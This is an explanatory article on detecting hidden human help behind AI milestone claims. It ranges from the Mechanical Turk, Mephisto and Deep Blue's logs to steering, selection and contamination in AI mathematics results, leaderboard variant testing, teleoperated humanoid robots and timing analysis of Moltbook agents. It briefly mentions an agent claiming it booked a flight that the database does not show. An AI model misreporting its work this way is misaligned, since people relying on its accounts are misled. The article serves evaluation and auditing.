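# Disputed AI milestone claims and how hidden assistance was ruled in or out

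## What counts as hidden help in a claim about AI

A milestone claim is a public statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has done something no such system had done before, such as beating a world chess champion or proving a theorem that mathematicians had left open. Doubters often accept that the chess was good or the proof correct, but ask whether the machine managed it alone. They suspect hidden assistance, which is any undisclosed contribution to a result from outside the system that gets the credit. This suspicion was justified for the Mechanical Turk, a chess automaton of 1770 with a human player concealed inside. Garry Kasparov also asked whether IBM's computer Deep Blue had played alone after he lost to it in 1997.

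Developers now often say in the claim itself whether the system had help. For example, the bibliography of *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) includes a paper called *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*. Aletheia is a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, and FirstProof is a set of ten research problems. A doubter would want to test the word "autonomously".

A model is the trained network that takes in text and produces more text. A harness (or scaffold) is the software around it, which gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, and a leaderboard ranks systems by their scores. A transcript is the full record of what a system was given and what it did during a run. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. For example,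 an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. The guide also points out that testing "an agent" means testing a harness and a model together.

Help can get into a result in five ways:

- An operator does the work, or part of it, while the machine appears to do it. A chess master sits in the cabinet and moves the automaton's arm.
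- Steering is human hints, corrections or suggested retries during a run. A mathematician reads over the model's shoulder and tells it to go back to its third idea.
- Selection is showing the best of several attempts without saying how many there were. A company publishes one fluent essay and deletes forty-nine.
- A harness becomes hidden help when the model alone gets the credit. A program makes the model check and rewrite its proof thirty times, and the announcement mentions only the model.
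- Leaked answers are solutions the system had already seen, or could look up. A model answers an exam question that sat, with its solution, in the data its developers trained it on (researchers call this contamination).

### When help is legitimate

Help is legitimate when the people making the claim disclose it and count it as part of the system they credit. A claim is false if it gives the system credit for something that came from elsewhere. Many claims fall between these two cases because their wording is literally true but still misleads most readers.

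*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes a good example of open steering. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked for several weeks on splitting the arrows of a certain network into three closed tours, each visiting every point once. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found a construction for networks of odd size on its thirty-first exploration, about an hour into a session run by Knuth's friend Filip Stappers. Stappers told the model to write up its progress after every program, repeated that instruction many times, and restarted the model when random errors stopped it. Knuth himself proved that the construction works. Stappers later suggested a particular piece of solving software for the even-sized case, and progress improved.

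Knuth reports the help Claude received, so readers can judge how much it mattered. The tip about the solver included some mathematics, while the reminder to keep notes included none. Even with this help, it is clearly accurate to say that Claude found the construction for odd sizes. It would have been false to say that Claude solved the problem and proved it alone, and Knuth does not claim that.

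Whether a result supports a claim about AI depends a good deal on which system the claim credits. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), the main paper on Aletheia, cites work in which a hand-built harness, with one part solving and another checking, raised three ordinary commercial models to gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That result supports a claim about the models inside that harness, but not the same claim about the models by themselves.

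Feng and colleagues want mathematicians to label results by degree of autonomy: H for primarily human work, C for collaboration in which both sides were essential, and A for essentially autonomous work. They also propose a "human-AI interaction card" that lists who contributed what and links to the raw prompts and outputs. Their card for one paper shows three human requests, each for a further case of the same calculation, and a fully correct solution after each. They grade that paper A, although humans wrote the final text. They also give an A to a batch of results in which humans corrected "minor inaccuracies". People can dispute whether a correction was minor, so the raw record is more useful than the letter. They also report that OpenAI, a competitor, admitted to undisclosed human guidance in its FirstProof solutions, but that admission doesn't establish how much guidance there was.

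A claim about AI can be inflated without any hidden help, so it is useful to establish what is being claimed before asking who did the work. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score is decent evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Some developers have presented it as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning, which the test does not establish even if the model produced every answer itself.

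### The arithmetic of selection

Selection is the one kind of help whose effect can be calculated. Suppose a single attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a system succeeds on one attempt in ten, the chance of at least one success in twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The system therefore looks close to dependable to anyone who sees only the best attempt. Engineers call this probability pass@k, where k is the number of attempts, and report it openly, which is fair when the user needs only one success. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) derives the same formula for a reporter who runs N tests where there is nothing to find and publishes only the most flattering result. At the usual 5% threshold,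 twenty such tests yield at least one "significant" result about 64% of the time.

The formula applies only when the attempts are independent and the success rate is for the particular problem, not an average across problems. Suppose a model always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine. Its average success rate is 0.1, but after twenty attempts at each problem it will still have solved only one in ten.

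When developers disclose how they selected results, readers can estimate how much the selection helped. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which introduced the text generator GPT-2, said that getting a good sample took "a few tries" and that about half the samples on familiar topics were reasonable. If each try has a 50% chance of producing a good sample, three independent tries will produce at least one 87.5% of the time. OpenAI also disclosed in a footnote that staff had picked the published samples by hand. Aletheia's FirstProof score is a clearer case because the results were also published separately for each version of the system. Feng and colleagues ran two versions and reported the better answer to each problem, which gave six correct out of ten by majority expert opinion. Separately, one version got four correct and the other got five.

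Researchers can select which problems to report, as well as which attempts. Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia 700 problems marked as open in a public list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It returned 212 candidate solutions. Human graders could settle 200 of these, and judged 137 to be fundamentally flawed and 13 to be correct answers to the question Erdős had meant. Only four of the 13 count as new, wholly or in part, because the other nine problems already had solutions in the literature. An announcement that Aletheia had solved four Erdős problems would be accurate, but it would give a quite different impression if it omitted that 700 were attempted.

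The number of attempts behind a leaderboard score is usually secret. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by public vote, before releasing Llama 4. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was due to chance, and a company free to withdraw the lower score would have benefited from it.

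Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that testing 27 related variants increases the lead needed to be convincing only as much as testing 5 to 19 independent models would, depending on how similar the variants are. Since outsiders cannot learn how many variants were tested, Yang and Chen instead estimate how many there could have been before a published lead stopped being convincing. In their audit of a different leaderboard, 391 of 394 claims that one model beat the next one down lacked statistical support even before any allowance for selection.

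A person who chooses among an AI's outputs can add only a limited amount of information to the result. Picking one item out of twenty adds at most log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A proof several pages long contains thousands of bits, so if someone finds one by choosing from twenty drafts, the proof was already in one of the drafts. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) shows a related result in statistics, that limiting the information a selection procedure uses also limits the bias it can introduce. But repeated choices add more information. A person who picks among twenty continuations at each of fifty steps can contribute up to 216 bits, and at that point they are steering the result.

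A few bits of outside help can also make a large difference. In Goldowsky's *How to Catch a Chess Cheater*, a profile of the cheating detector Ken Regan, former world champion Viswanathan Anand estimates that one yes-or-no answer per game about whether a sacrifice is sound could be worth 150 rating points. Regan considers the estimate reliable. Counting bits therefore limits how much information could have come from outside, but not how much it helped.

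### What makes a finding count

In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik's opponents in the world championship match accused him of consulting a chess program in his private bathroom. They published figures showing how often his moves matched the first choice of the program Fritz 9. The figures didn't resolve the accusation, because nobody had established how often a player of his strength matches Fritz without help.

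The missing quantity was one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a finding if there was help divided by its probability if there was none. Multiplying the prior odds of help, meaning the odds before the finding, by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds, however suspicious the finding looks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer puts the chance that someone steered a celebrated run at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The observer then learns that the system paused for a long time before the crucial step. Such pauses occur in 90% of steered runs and 60% of unsteered ones, because hard steps take machines longer too. A pause is therefore 1.5 times as likely in a steered run, which raises the probability of steering to 27%. Now suppose instead that an investigator searches the team's messages and finds one in which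 a colleague supplies the crucial step. The search had a 30% chance of finding such a message if the run was steered, and a 0.3% chance of finding something that merely looked like one if it wasn't. The find is therefore 100 times as likely if the run was steered, which raises the odds of steering to 25 to 1, or a probability of 96%.

After 2006, Regan developed software that measures how far a player's moves exceed what their rating predicts, in standard deviations. The Bulgarian player Borislav Ivanov scored 5.09, which Goldowsky translates as less than one chance in five million of making such moves independently. That is the probability of the moves given honest play, not the probability that Ivanov was honest. The difference matters when investigators screen many people, because some honest players will score high by chance. An honest player scores 3.0 or more about once in 740 times,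 so by the same selection formula, the chance that at least one player does so in a tournament of a thousand honest players is roughly three in four. Regan would accept a single score above 5.0, or several slightly lower ones, as sufficient proof of cheating. Otherwise, he would also want physical or behavioural evidence.

### Why help is easier to prove than to exclude

If the investigator searches the messages and finds nothing, the suspicion of steering falls only from 20% to 15%. Finding evidence of steering would have made it almost certain, but an empty result is weak evidence against it. That result had a 70% chance if there was steering and a 99.7% chance if there was none, a ratio of about 0.7.

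A search can rule out hidden help only if it covers every channel through which help could have come. Suppose the 20% suspicion is divided equally among the five kinds of help, at 4% each, and investigators rule out four of them with certainty. The chance that the fifth was used is then 0.04/0.84, or just under 5%, and checking the first four more carefully will not lower it.

Feng and colleagues found that four of the Erdős problems Aletheia solved correctly already had solutions in the literature. One was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. They read the system's reasoning logs and concluded that it had not copied the published solutions during the run. The logs could not rule out that it had absorbed them during training, and the researchers conceded that this might have happened, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

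### The opposite error

Critics can also be too suspicious. Showing that a famous result was the best of twenty attempts corrects the claim, but it doesn't show that the system lacks the ability. Choosing among attempts cannot produce a success if the chance of success on each attempt is zero. If the system succeeds one time in ten, the right conclusion is that its success rate is lower than the claim implied. Knuth, who had been sceptical of generative AI, responded to the news from Stappers by writing that he would have to revise his opinions "one of these days".

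Weak tests can miss real abilities even when no one is suspicious. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores zero over a hundred attempts at a task, the usual cause is a broken task. It also describes a model that failed a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Anthropic reports that the choice of harness also substantially affects results on long programming jobs. Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia's thirteen successful Erdős problems to Gemini Deep Think, a different system built on the same underlying model. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice the computing power. The comparison favors Aletheia because the list included only problems it had solved. Even so, testing only Deep Think would have missed five problems that the underlying model could solve in another harness.

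When an ability is dangerous, underestimating it can do more harm than overestimating it. If a system succeeds at a harmful task 5% of the time, a tester who makes twenty independent attempts has a 36% chance of seeing only failures. A criminal who can make a hundred attempts, and can recognise a success, has a more than 99% chance of getting one. Safety testers therefore work on elicitation, the effort to draw out a system's full ability, and they treat a good harness and many retries as part of a proper test.

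## Physical inspection of chess automata and robots

The most direct way to check a machine for a hidden person is to open it and look. Exhibitors of the Mechanical Turk invited audiences to look inside before the games, and for decades they saw only clockwork. Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official, first showed the machine to the Empress Maria Theresa in 1770. It was a life-sized figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a wooden chest with a chessboard on top. After Kempelen's death, the showman Johann Maelzel bought the machine and later took it to America, where it burned in a museum fire in 1854.

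### How the Turk hid a chess master

The chest was three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high. Silas Weir Mitchell, whose father was one of its last owners, described the interior in *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857), which the chess writer batgirl has put online. A small cupboard packed with thin brass machinery took up about a third of the chest's length. A larger, almost empty cupboard stood beside it, and a drawer ran underneath both. The drawer looked as deep as the chest but stopped well short of the back, leaving a trough about a foot wide. The operator sat in this trough on a low seat that slid along greased iron rails, with his legs stretched out behind the drawer.

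The trick depended on the order in which the exhibitor opened the doors. George Allen, a professor of Greek in Philadelphia, worked it out from earlier witnesses for Fiske's *The Book of the First American Chess Congress* (1859):

1. The exhibitor opened the small cupboard at the front and held a candle at its back door, so that light flickered through the machinery. The operator was sitting in the large cupboard, which was still shut.
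2. The exhibitor locked that back door, walked round to the front and pulled out the drawer. Meanwhile the operator slid across behind the machinery in the small cupboard, where a screen hid him.
3. The exhibitor opened the large cupboard, which the operator had just left, and held the candle there too.
4. He wheeled the whole chest round with its front doors swinging loose, and lifted the figure's robes to show more machinery.

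The audience had now looked into both cupboards, but never into the whole chest at once. The back door of the small cupboard stayed locked from the second step onward.

Once the doors were shut, the operator swung the sham machinery against the walls to make room and worked by candlelight. He couldn't see the board above him, so he tracked the opponent's moves with magnets. The opponent's pieces contained magnets, and a small iron disc hung on a lever under each of the 64 squares. When the opponent lifted a piece, the disc beneath it dropped and swung for some seconds. When the opponent put the piece down on another square, the disc there jumped up. The operator copied the move onto a pegged board in front of him. He replied using a pantograph, a linkage of rods that reproduces a movement elsewhere. Putting its point into a hole on his own board brought the Turk's hand over the matching square,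 and a slight twist opened or closed the fingers. The Turk's own pieces needed no magnets because the operator knew where he had moved them.

### What the investigators got right and wrong

Joseph Friedrich von Racknitz, a court official in Dresden, built his own model of Kempelen's automaton and published drawings of it in 1789. Evans (1939) explains in *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton* that Racknitz correctly guessed that the hidden player used magnets to follow the opponent's moves, although his model had magnetised needles where Kempelen used iron discs. Racknitz didn't discover that the player changed position during the inspection. In his model, the player lay behind the drawer throughout, which required someone very small.

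In *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player* (1821), Robert Willis, later a professor at Cambridge, showed that a full-sized adult could stay hidden inside the Turk by shifting about while the exhibitor, Maelzel, opened the doors in a fixed order. Willis also watched the winding key. A clockwork motor needs winding in proportion to the work it does, but the Turk once made 63 moves on a single winding, while at other times Maelzel rewound it after seven moves, three, and once none. The key also seemed to make the same number of turns each time. Willis inferred that it drove nothing except perhaps a ratchet that made the sound of winding.

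This is strong evidence because a working motor would almost never behave that way. It rules out clockwork as the source of the moves, but doesn't establish where the player was. Willis mistakenly thought the player sat up inside the figure, looked at the board through its waistcoat and put his own arm into its sleeve. Willis had shown that a person could play this way, and he claimed only that this made a hidden person probable.

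Philip Thicknesse, who denounced the Turk in a 1785 pamphlet, had earlier exposed a coach that supposedly moved without horses. Charles Godfrey Gümpel, who built a later chess figure, retells the story in a pamphlet reproduced in batgirl's *Mephisto the Magnificent*. Three hundred people had paid to see the coach. Thicknesse said that a man was turning one of the wheels by walking inside it, and snuff thrown into the wheel made the man sneeze. The coach's owner had no control over this test, unlike Kempelen and Maelzel, who controlled every stage of the Turk's inspections.

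In Baltimore in May 1827, two boys on the roof of a shed overlooking the space behind Maelzel's curtain saw the Turk's operator climb out. Allen relates that after the chess part of the show, Maelzel threw open the shutters because of the heat and took the top off the chest, and a tall man in shirtsleeves emerged. The boys recognised him as William Schlumberger, Maelzel's assistant. The *Baltimore Gazette* printed the story on 1 June, but hardly anyone believed that so famous a secret was so simple. The *National Intelligencer* in Washington, a more prestigious paper, suggested that Maelzel had planted the story as publicity. Evans records from the diary of Robert Gilmor, a Baltimore merchant who also watched the Turk that month, that he dismissed the idea of a concealed man as "a contemptible trick" unworthy of the inventor. Gilmor decided instead that Maelzel was pressing secret keys under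 the edge of the table, though he later changed his mind.

Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and published *Maelzel's Chess Player* in the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836. His best-known argument, that the Turk could not be a pure machine because it sometimes lost, is a bad one. Poe held that a pure machine "would always win", reasoning that anyone who found the principle for making a machine play chess could extend it until the machine won one game, and then extend it again until it won every game. The Library of America, in *From Ambrose Bierce* (2018), calls this overconfidence in logic-based technology. A machine can follow its rules correctly and still play badly because the rules are poor, which is why chess programs lost to people for decades. Since a weak machine and a human would both lose some games, the Turk's losses were hardly evidence either way.

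Poe had much better evidence about Schlumberger. People saw him just before and just after performances but never during them, and when he fell ill on an earlier visit to Richmond, the exhibitions stopped. Schlumberger being the player would explain this pattern, which would otherwise be a considerable coincidence. Poe didn't know whether Schlumberger played chess, but Schlumberger had taught it at the Café de la Régence in Paris, where the best players in France met. Poe also thought that the figure contained mirrors and, like Willis, that the player was inside its body.

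Several of these sceptics relied on the premise that no machine could ever play chess. Willis called chess "the province of intellect alone". Gümpel tried to prove the premise with arithmetic. He estimated that a chess machine would need a hole drilled in metal for each of 10^32 positions. A workman drilling 12,000 holes a day for 50 years would finish about 200 million, so the job would take the working lives of 5 × 10^23 men. Gümpel assumed that a machine must store an answer to every position, but it could work the answer out instead. By 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo had built an electrical machine that could win the ending of king and rook against king, and anyone applying the sceptics' premise would have wrongly called it a fraud.

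Jacques Mouret, a former operator, had leaked the secret to a French magazine in 1834, and a French chess journal republished his account with more detail in 1836. But the 1857 article was the first full explanation from people who had owned and repaired the machine. Mitchell's father had bought it in 1840 for $400, on behalf of a club of about 75 subscribers, and restored it from five crates of mixed parts. He found no sign that it had ever worked without someone inside. His account contained mistakes because he dictated it nearly twenty years later. He remembered the exhibitor opening all the front doors at once, with the operator already behind the small machinery. Allen corrected the order two years later. He also showed that Mitchell's father, who read no German, had mistaken Racknitz's drawings for pictures of the real Turk, and so wrongly believed that Kempelen had needed a tiny operator.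 Taking the machine apart had shown how a person could fit inside, but Allen needed reports from people who had watched the exhibitor to learn what he did on stage.

### Mephisto and the empty cabinet

Ajeeb, an imitation of the Turk first shown in London in 1868, also hid its players inside and still drew crowds in the 1920s. Gümpel, who made artificial limbs, was disgusted by such machines and spent seven years building a figure that nobody could hide in. He showed it in London in 1878 as Mephisto, a slim red devil in an armchair at an ordinary open table.

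Visitors could inspect Mephisto while it was playing. *Mephisto revisited*, by batgirl, reprints an 1879 article by the astronomer Richard Proctor, who watched an assistant pass a book between the figure and its seat during a game, with the upper body open to view. Proctor was certain that nobody was in the figure, the seat or the table, and he was right. Mephisto also kept playing when paper covers screened the board, which ruled out a confederate watching through mirrors. But a strong human player, usually the master Isidor Gunsberg, chose every move from somewhere else. Proctor guessed that the player was under the floor, and later historians put him in another room, connected to Mephisto by electrical and mechanical links.

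Willis's 1821 classification of automata had included this arrangement, in which real machinery is secretly linked to a human outside. He rejected it for the Turk because the exhibitor often stood too far from the chest for any wire or magnet to work. His argument was reasonable at the time, but it excluded only the kinds of link he knew to look for, and electricity made it out of date within sixty years.

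Proctor learned more from one of Mephisto's mistakes than from the open figure. Mephisto once replied before an opponent had let go of his piece. The opponent put Mephisto's piece back and finished his own move differently. On its next turn, Mephisto reached for its piece on the square it had been moved from, closed its fingers on nothing and rapped the table. Proctor concluded that the board transmitted only the opponent's moves, so the hidden player could not tell that someone had moved Mephisto's piece.

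Unlike Maelzel, Gümpel freely admitted that there was a concealed player, according to Proctor, and challenged visitors to work out the method. He was less candid in his pamphlet, where he claimed that the figure produces its effects "without the aid of a confederate" and then asked how the "guiding intelligence" knows the moves.

### Humanoid robots

A humanoid robot can also have a remote operator, connected by radio instead of wires like Mephisto's. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks, played games and chatted with guests at a company event near Los Angeles. Bloomberg reported a few days later that the robots had walked under their own control, but that employees elsewhere had overseen many of the interactions. At least one robot told a guest that a human was assisting it, so the help wasn't entirely secret, though people watching short clips online could easily have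 missed it. Opening an Optimus would not have shown whether it had an operator, because the cameras, motors and radio inside would probably also be found in a robot that worked without one.

As with Mephisto, a mistake was more revealing. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus handing out water knocked over some bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Many viewers thought the gesture looked like someone taking off a virtual-reality headset. This is decent evidence of a human operator, since the robot had no headset to remove, but not proof. Developers also train robots on recordings of human operators, and the robot could have learned the gesture from those.

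When the Chinese carmaker Xpeng presented its humanoid robot IRON in November 2025, the robot walked so smoothly that people online insisted there was a person inside, as skeptics had suspected of the Turk. Xpeng's staff responded by cutting open the covering on one leg in front of an audience, and the robot walked on with its machinery showing. This was good evidence against a hidden person, and much better than opening the Turk's doors, because a human leg could not fit in the same space as the metal one. It did not show whether software chose the steps as the robot walked, a person directed them, or engineers had programmed the whole walk in advance.

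Some companies now openly sell remote operation. In October 2025, the Norwegian-American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 home robot. If NEO can't do a chore on its own, the owner can book a 1X employee to watch through its cameras and guide it. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, a person in a headset controlled everything the reporter saw it do. Buyers who know this can weigh the price and the loss of privacy, as can passengers in driverless cars that call on remote staff. But the disclosure doesn't establish how much NEO can do alone.

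Some contests now account for remote control in their scoring. At the Beijing half-marathon for humanoid robots in April 2026, the organisers added a penalty to the times of remotely controlled entries. A self-navigating robot from the phone maker Honor won in a little over 50 minutes, although a remotely controlled one had crossed the line about two minutes sooner.

### Tests for what inspection misses

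A thorough inspection can settle whether there is a person inside. It has to expose the whole interior at once, preferably while the machine is working, and the inspector has to choose where to look. Remote operators and rehearsed routines need different tests:

| Possible explanation | Open the machine | Cut its communications | Let a stranger choose the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person inside | Exposes it | Misses it | Misses it |
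| Remote operator | Misses it | Exposes it | Misses it |
| Rehearsed routine | Misses it | Misses it | Exposes it |

Inspectors can cut a robot's communications by putting it in a room that blocks radio signals and unplugging every cable. If it keeps working, nobody outside is controlling it, but if it stops, the result is ambiguous. Many robots run part of their software on distant computers, so losing the connection would stop them even if no person were controlling them. Inspectors can move those computers into the sealed room or, where that is impractical, have an independent observer watch everyone who has access to the connection. The developers should also stay out of the robot's sight and hearing, since even a horse, Clever Hans, could pick up answers from its questioner's unconscious movements.

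The Turk's act also relied on rehearsal. Maelzel preferred endgames to full games, and carried a book of seventeen positions arranged so that the Turk moved first and won. In Baltimore he offered one of these to a young doctor, Joshua Cohen, and let him choose a side. Cohen took the side that looked weaker, suspecting it was really the stronger, and after an hour was about to give checkmate. Allen writes that Maelzel politely asked him to make an illegal move instead, to show how the Turk corrected it, and the game ended there. Letting Cohen choose his side was enough to defeat the routine, even with a position from Maelzel's own book.

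A stranger testing a robot should have more freedom than Cohen did, and should bring the objects, arrange the room and name the task only after the developers have left. A robot that fails may still be good at the tasks it has practised, so the stranger should set several tasks, starting with ones similar to the demonstration and making each less similar. The stranger also has to do this while the robot's communications are cut, because if the two tests take place on different days, the robot can pass the first with a remote operator's help and the second by running a rehearsed routine.

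## Logs and behavioural traces, from Deep Blue to AI agents

The best place to look for evidence that a person had helped IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was the machine's own record of its calculations. Opening up the machine would not have settled the question, because a person could have helped by typing in a single move. IBM kept the record, and people argued about it for the next twenty years.

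Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played six games against Deep Blue in New York in May 1997. He had beaten an earlier version the year before. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that the machine had 512 special-purpose chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov won game 1 and lost game 2. After drawing game 3, he suggested to the audience that human players might have been making moves for the machine. He drew the next two games, then lost the last game and the match, 3½ to 2½.

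### A bishop move and a missed draw

After 35 moves of game 2, each side had a queen, two rooks, a bishop and seven pawns. Deep Blue, playing White, could move its queen to b6 and soon win two pawns. Chess programs of the time rarely passed up such a gain. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reprints notes by the grandmaster John Nunn explaining why it was a trap. While White's queen took the pawns, Kasparov would push his pawn from e5 to e4, opening lines for an attack.

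Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns on move 36, and on move 37 it moved its bishop to e4, directly in front of the pawn Kasparov wanted to advance. The bishop captured nothing and gave no check, but it left Black without a plan. Giving up a sure gain to limit an opponent's chances is typical of strong human players. Nunn remarked that most programs, including the leading commercial ones, chose to win the pawns. Silver says the pawn exchange made Kasparov suspicious, while Schaeffer and Plaat say it was the bishop move. Both moves were part of the same plan.

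Kasparov resigned eight moves after the bishop move. Analysts online soon found that he could probably have drawn by moving his queen to e3 and then checking White's king indefinitely. Kasparov argued that a machine capable of the bishop move could not have missed such an easy draw.

Schaeffer and Plaat had an ordinary explanation for both moves, which was that a chess program looks only a limited number of moves ahead. Deep Blue at first rated the queen move highest, but its score dropped sharply as the search went deeper. The program then spent about 15 minutes on the decision, instead of its usual three, and found the bishop move. It could search deep enough to find that move, but the drawing line was slightly too long for it to find.

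Their explanation is convincing about the missed draw. Kasparov missed it too, and a grandmaster secretly advising IBM might also have missed it, so the mistake was about as likely with help as without. The explanation is less conclusive about the bishop move, because only IBM could know what the program had calculated during the 15 minutes that anyone in the room could time.

### The logs IBM kept

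The rules allowed IBM's team to change Deep Blue between games, including by correcting faults or adding prepared opening moves overnight. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked full-time on its chess knowledge since August 1996. Human help was cheating only if it came during a game. In game 6, Deep Blue gave up a knight on its eighth move and soon won. Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* quotes Kasparov's later comment that the machine had replied so quickly that the move must have been "already put in". If he was right, a person had chosen the move that decided the match in advance, as the rules permitted.

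On its 44th move of game 1, in a lost position, Deep Blue moved a rook for no visible reason. Murray Campbell, one of its programmers, explained years later that a bug had kept the program from choosing a move, so it had defaulted to an arbitrary one. By a widely repeated account, Kasparov's camp looked for a purpose and decided that the machine had calculated far enough ahead to find that the better-looking moves also lost. They could not tell from the move alone whether it came from a bug or extraordinary foresight, but the log would have shown which.

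IBM refused to give Kasparov the logs of game 2 during the match, but later posted them on its website. It had a good reason to wait, since Kasparov could have used the logs to learn how the machine evaluated positions before his remaining games. It also had a strong interest in the result, and its shares had risen by more than $4 after game 2. A commenter on Silver's article, posting as Benjamin, attributes the delay to indifference and says that IBM gave him copies in 1997. Benjamin had worked for IBM, so any copies he held would not have been in independent custody.

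The logs list the lines of play that the program considered, with their scores and the depth of the search. According to another of the comments in Benjamin's name, they show every move Deep Blue played as its preferred choice just before it played it. That is what the logs would show if nobody had interfered, though a sceptical reader replied that IBM could have edited them to look that way. There is no evidence that IBM did, and the published logs still weaken the accusation somewhat. For it to be true, one person must have overridden one move, and the team must now also have falsified a technical record and kept quiet about both.

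Silver ran the position through three of the strongest programs of 2015, Komodo 8, Houdini 4 and Stockfish 6, and all three chose Deep Blue's pawn exchange. Komodo also rated the queen move as fine, provided White followed it with the bishop move instead of taking pawns. So a machine could find the play that Kasparov thought only a few top players could find, and it wasn't the only good plan. These programs are much stronger than Deep Blue, though, so their choices can't establish what Deep Blue would have chosen. That would have required testing the same position on Deep Blue itself, but IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine.

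Kasparov's view wavered from the start. He repeated the accusation after game 6, and about a week later praised the machine for "a very human sense of danger". In *Deep Thinking* (2017), written with Mig Greengard, he says that he used to answer "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue had cheated, but now answers no. Modern programs had lowered his opinion of both the machine's play and his own. He still thought that IBM had put winning ahead of fair competition and science.

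### Timing the agents on Moltbook

People who watch AI agents from outside seldom have logs, even disputed ones, so they rely on the agents' public posts and timestamps. In early 2026, these were used as evidence in an argument about Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only that opened in late January. Within days, agents there seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database. Its records showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook advertised. Journalists at 404 Media found that people could also use the open database to post as any agent.

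Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents acting alone from agents that people were prompting. Agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness whose "heartbeat" timer wakes the agent to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent following its timer should post at even intervals, while a person would prompt it at irregular times. The measure of regularity was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.18, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours give about 1.4. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1.0 as human-influenced.

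Of 55,932 agents, only 9,838 had made the five posts needed for a score. Of those, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as in between. The human-influenced group was therefore slightly less than a tenth of all the agents in the data.

The method can easily mistake an independent agent for a prompted one, because an agent that runs on a regular timer may still post at irregular intervals. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability q each time. The number of wakings from one post to the next has a mean of 1/q and a standard deviation of √(1 − q)/q, so the agent's score is √(1 − q). If it posts half the time, it scores 0.71 and is classed as ambiguous, although nobody has prompted it. It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wakings to be classed as autonomous.

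Interruptions distort the scores more. Moltbook went offline on 31 January and came back on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times given in the paper are almost 68 hours apart. An agent with 52 intervals of exactly four hours and one of 68 hours, caused by the shutdown, would score about 1.7, well into the human-influenced range. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second before calculating the scores, but does not mention removing the shutdown. From 7 to 10 February, 39.3% of active agents counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the whole fortnight. The shutdown could explain some of that gap, and so could the shorter period, which leaves less time for anything to disturb an agent's rhythm.

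Software activity can also be extremely irregular without any human prompting. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of a 40-day period and found that 99 had irregular timing, with bursts of activity separated by silences. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no human could do by hand. These figures combine posts and comments, while Li used only posts, so they don't directly refute the 54.8%, but they do undermine the assumption behind it. The two papers also differ on the timer's interval, which Zerhoudi and colleagues put at 30 minutes by default and Li at four hours or more.

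One of Moltbook's best-known agents, eudaemon_0, had the same uneven rhythm. According to *Autoreflection* (2026), 48% of the gaps between its comments were under five seconds, and some comments of more than 500 characters appeared milliseconds apart. Such speed is strong evidence that software was posting, but it doesn't show who decided what the software should post.

Li had no set of agents whose true status was known, and found no link between timing and signs of human involvement in the text, such as advertising. The main check was therefore the shutdown, after which every owner had to log their agent in again. Among agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes to confirm that human-operated agents returned first. But Li also reports a surge of regular agents over the first few days, explaining that they "resumed posting before human operators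 re-engaged". These accounts contradict each other, and if either order of return counts as confirmation, the shutdown barely tests the method. In any case, an early return is better evidence that an owner was attentive than that a human wrote the agent's posts.

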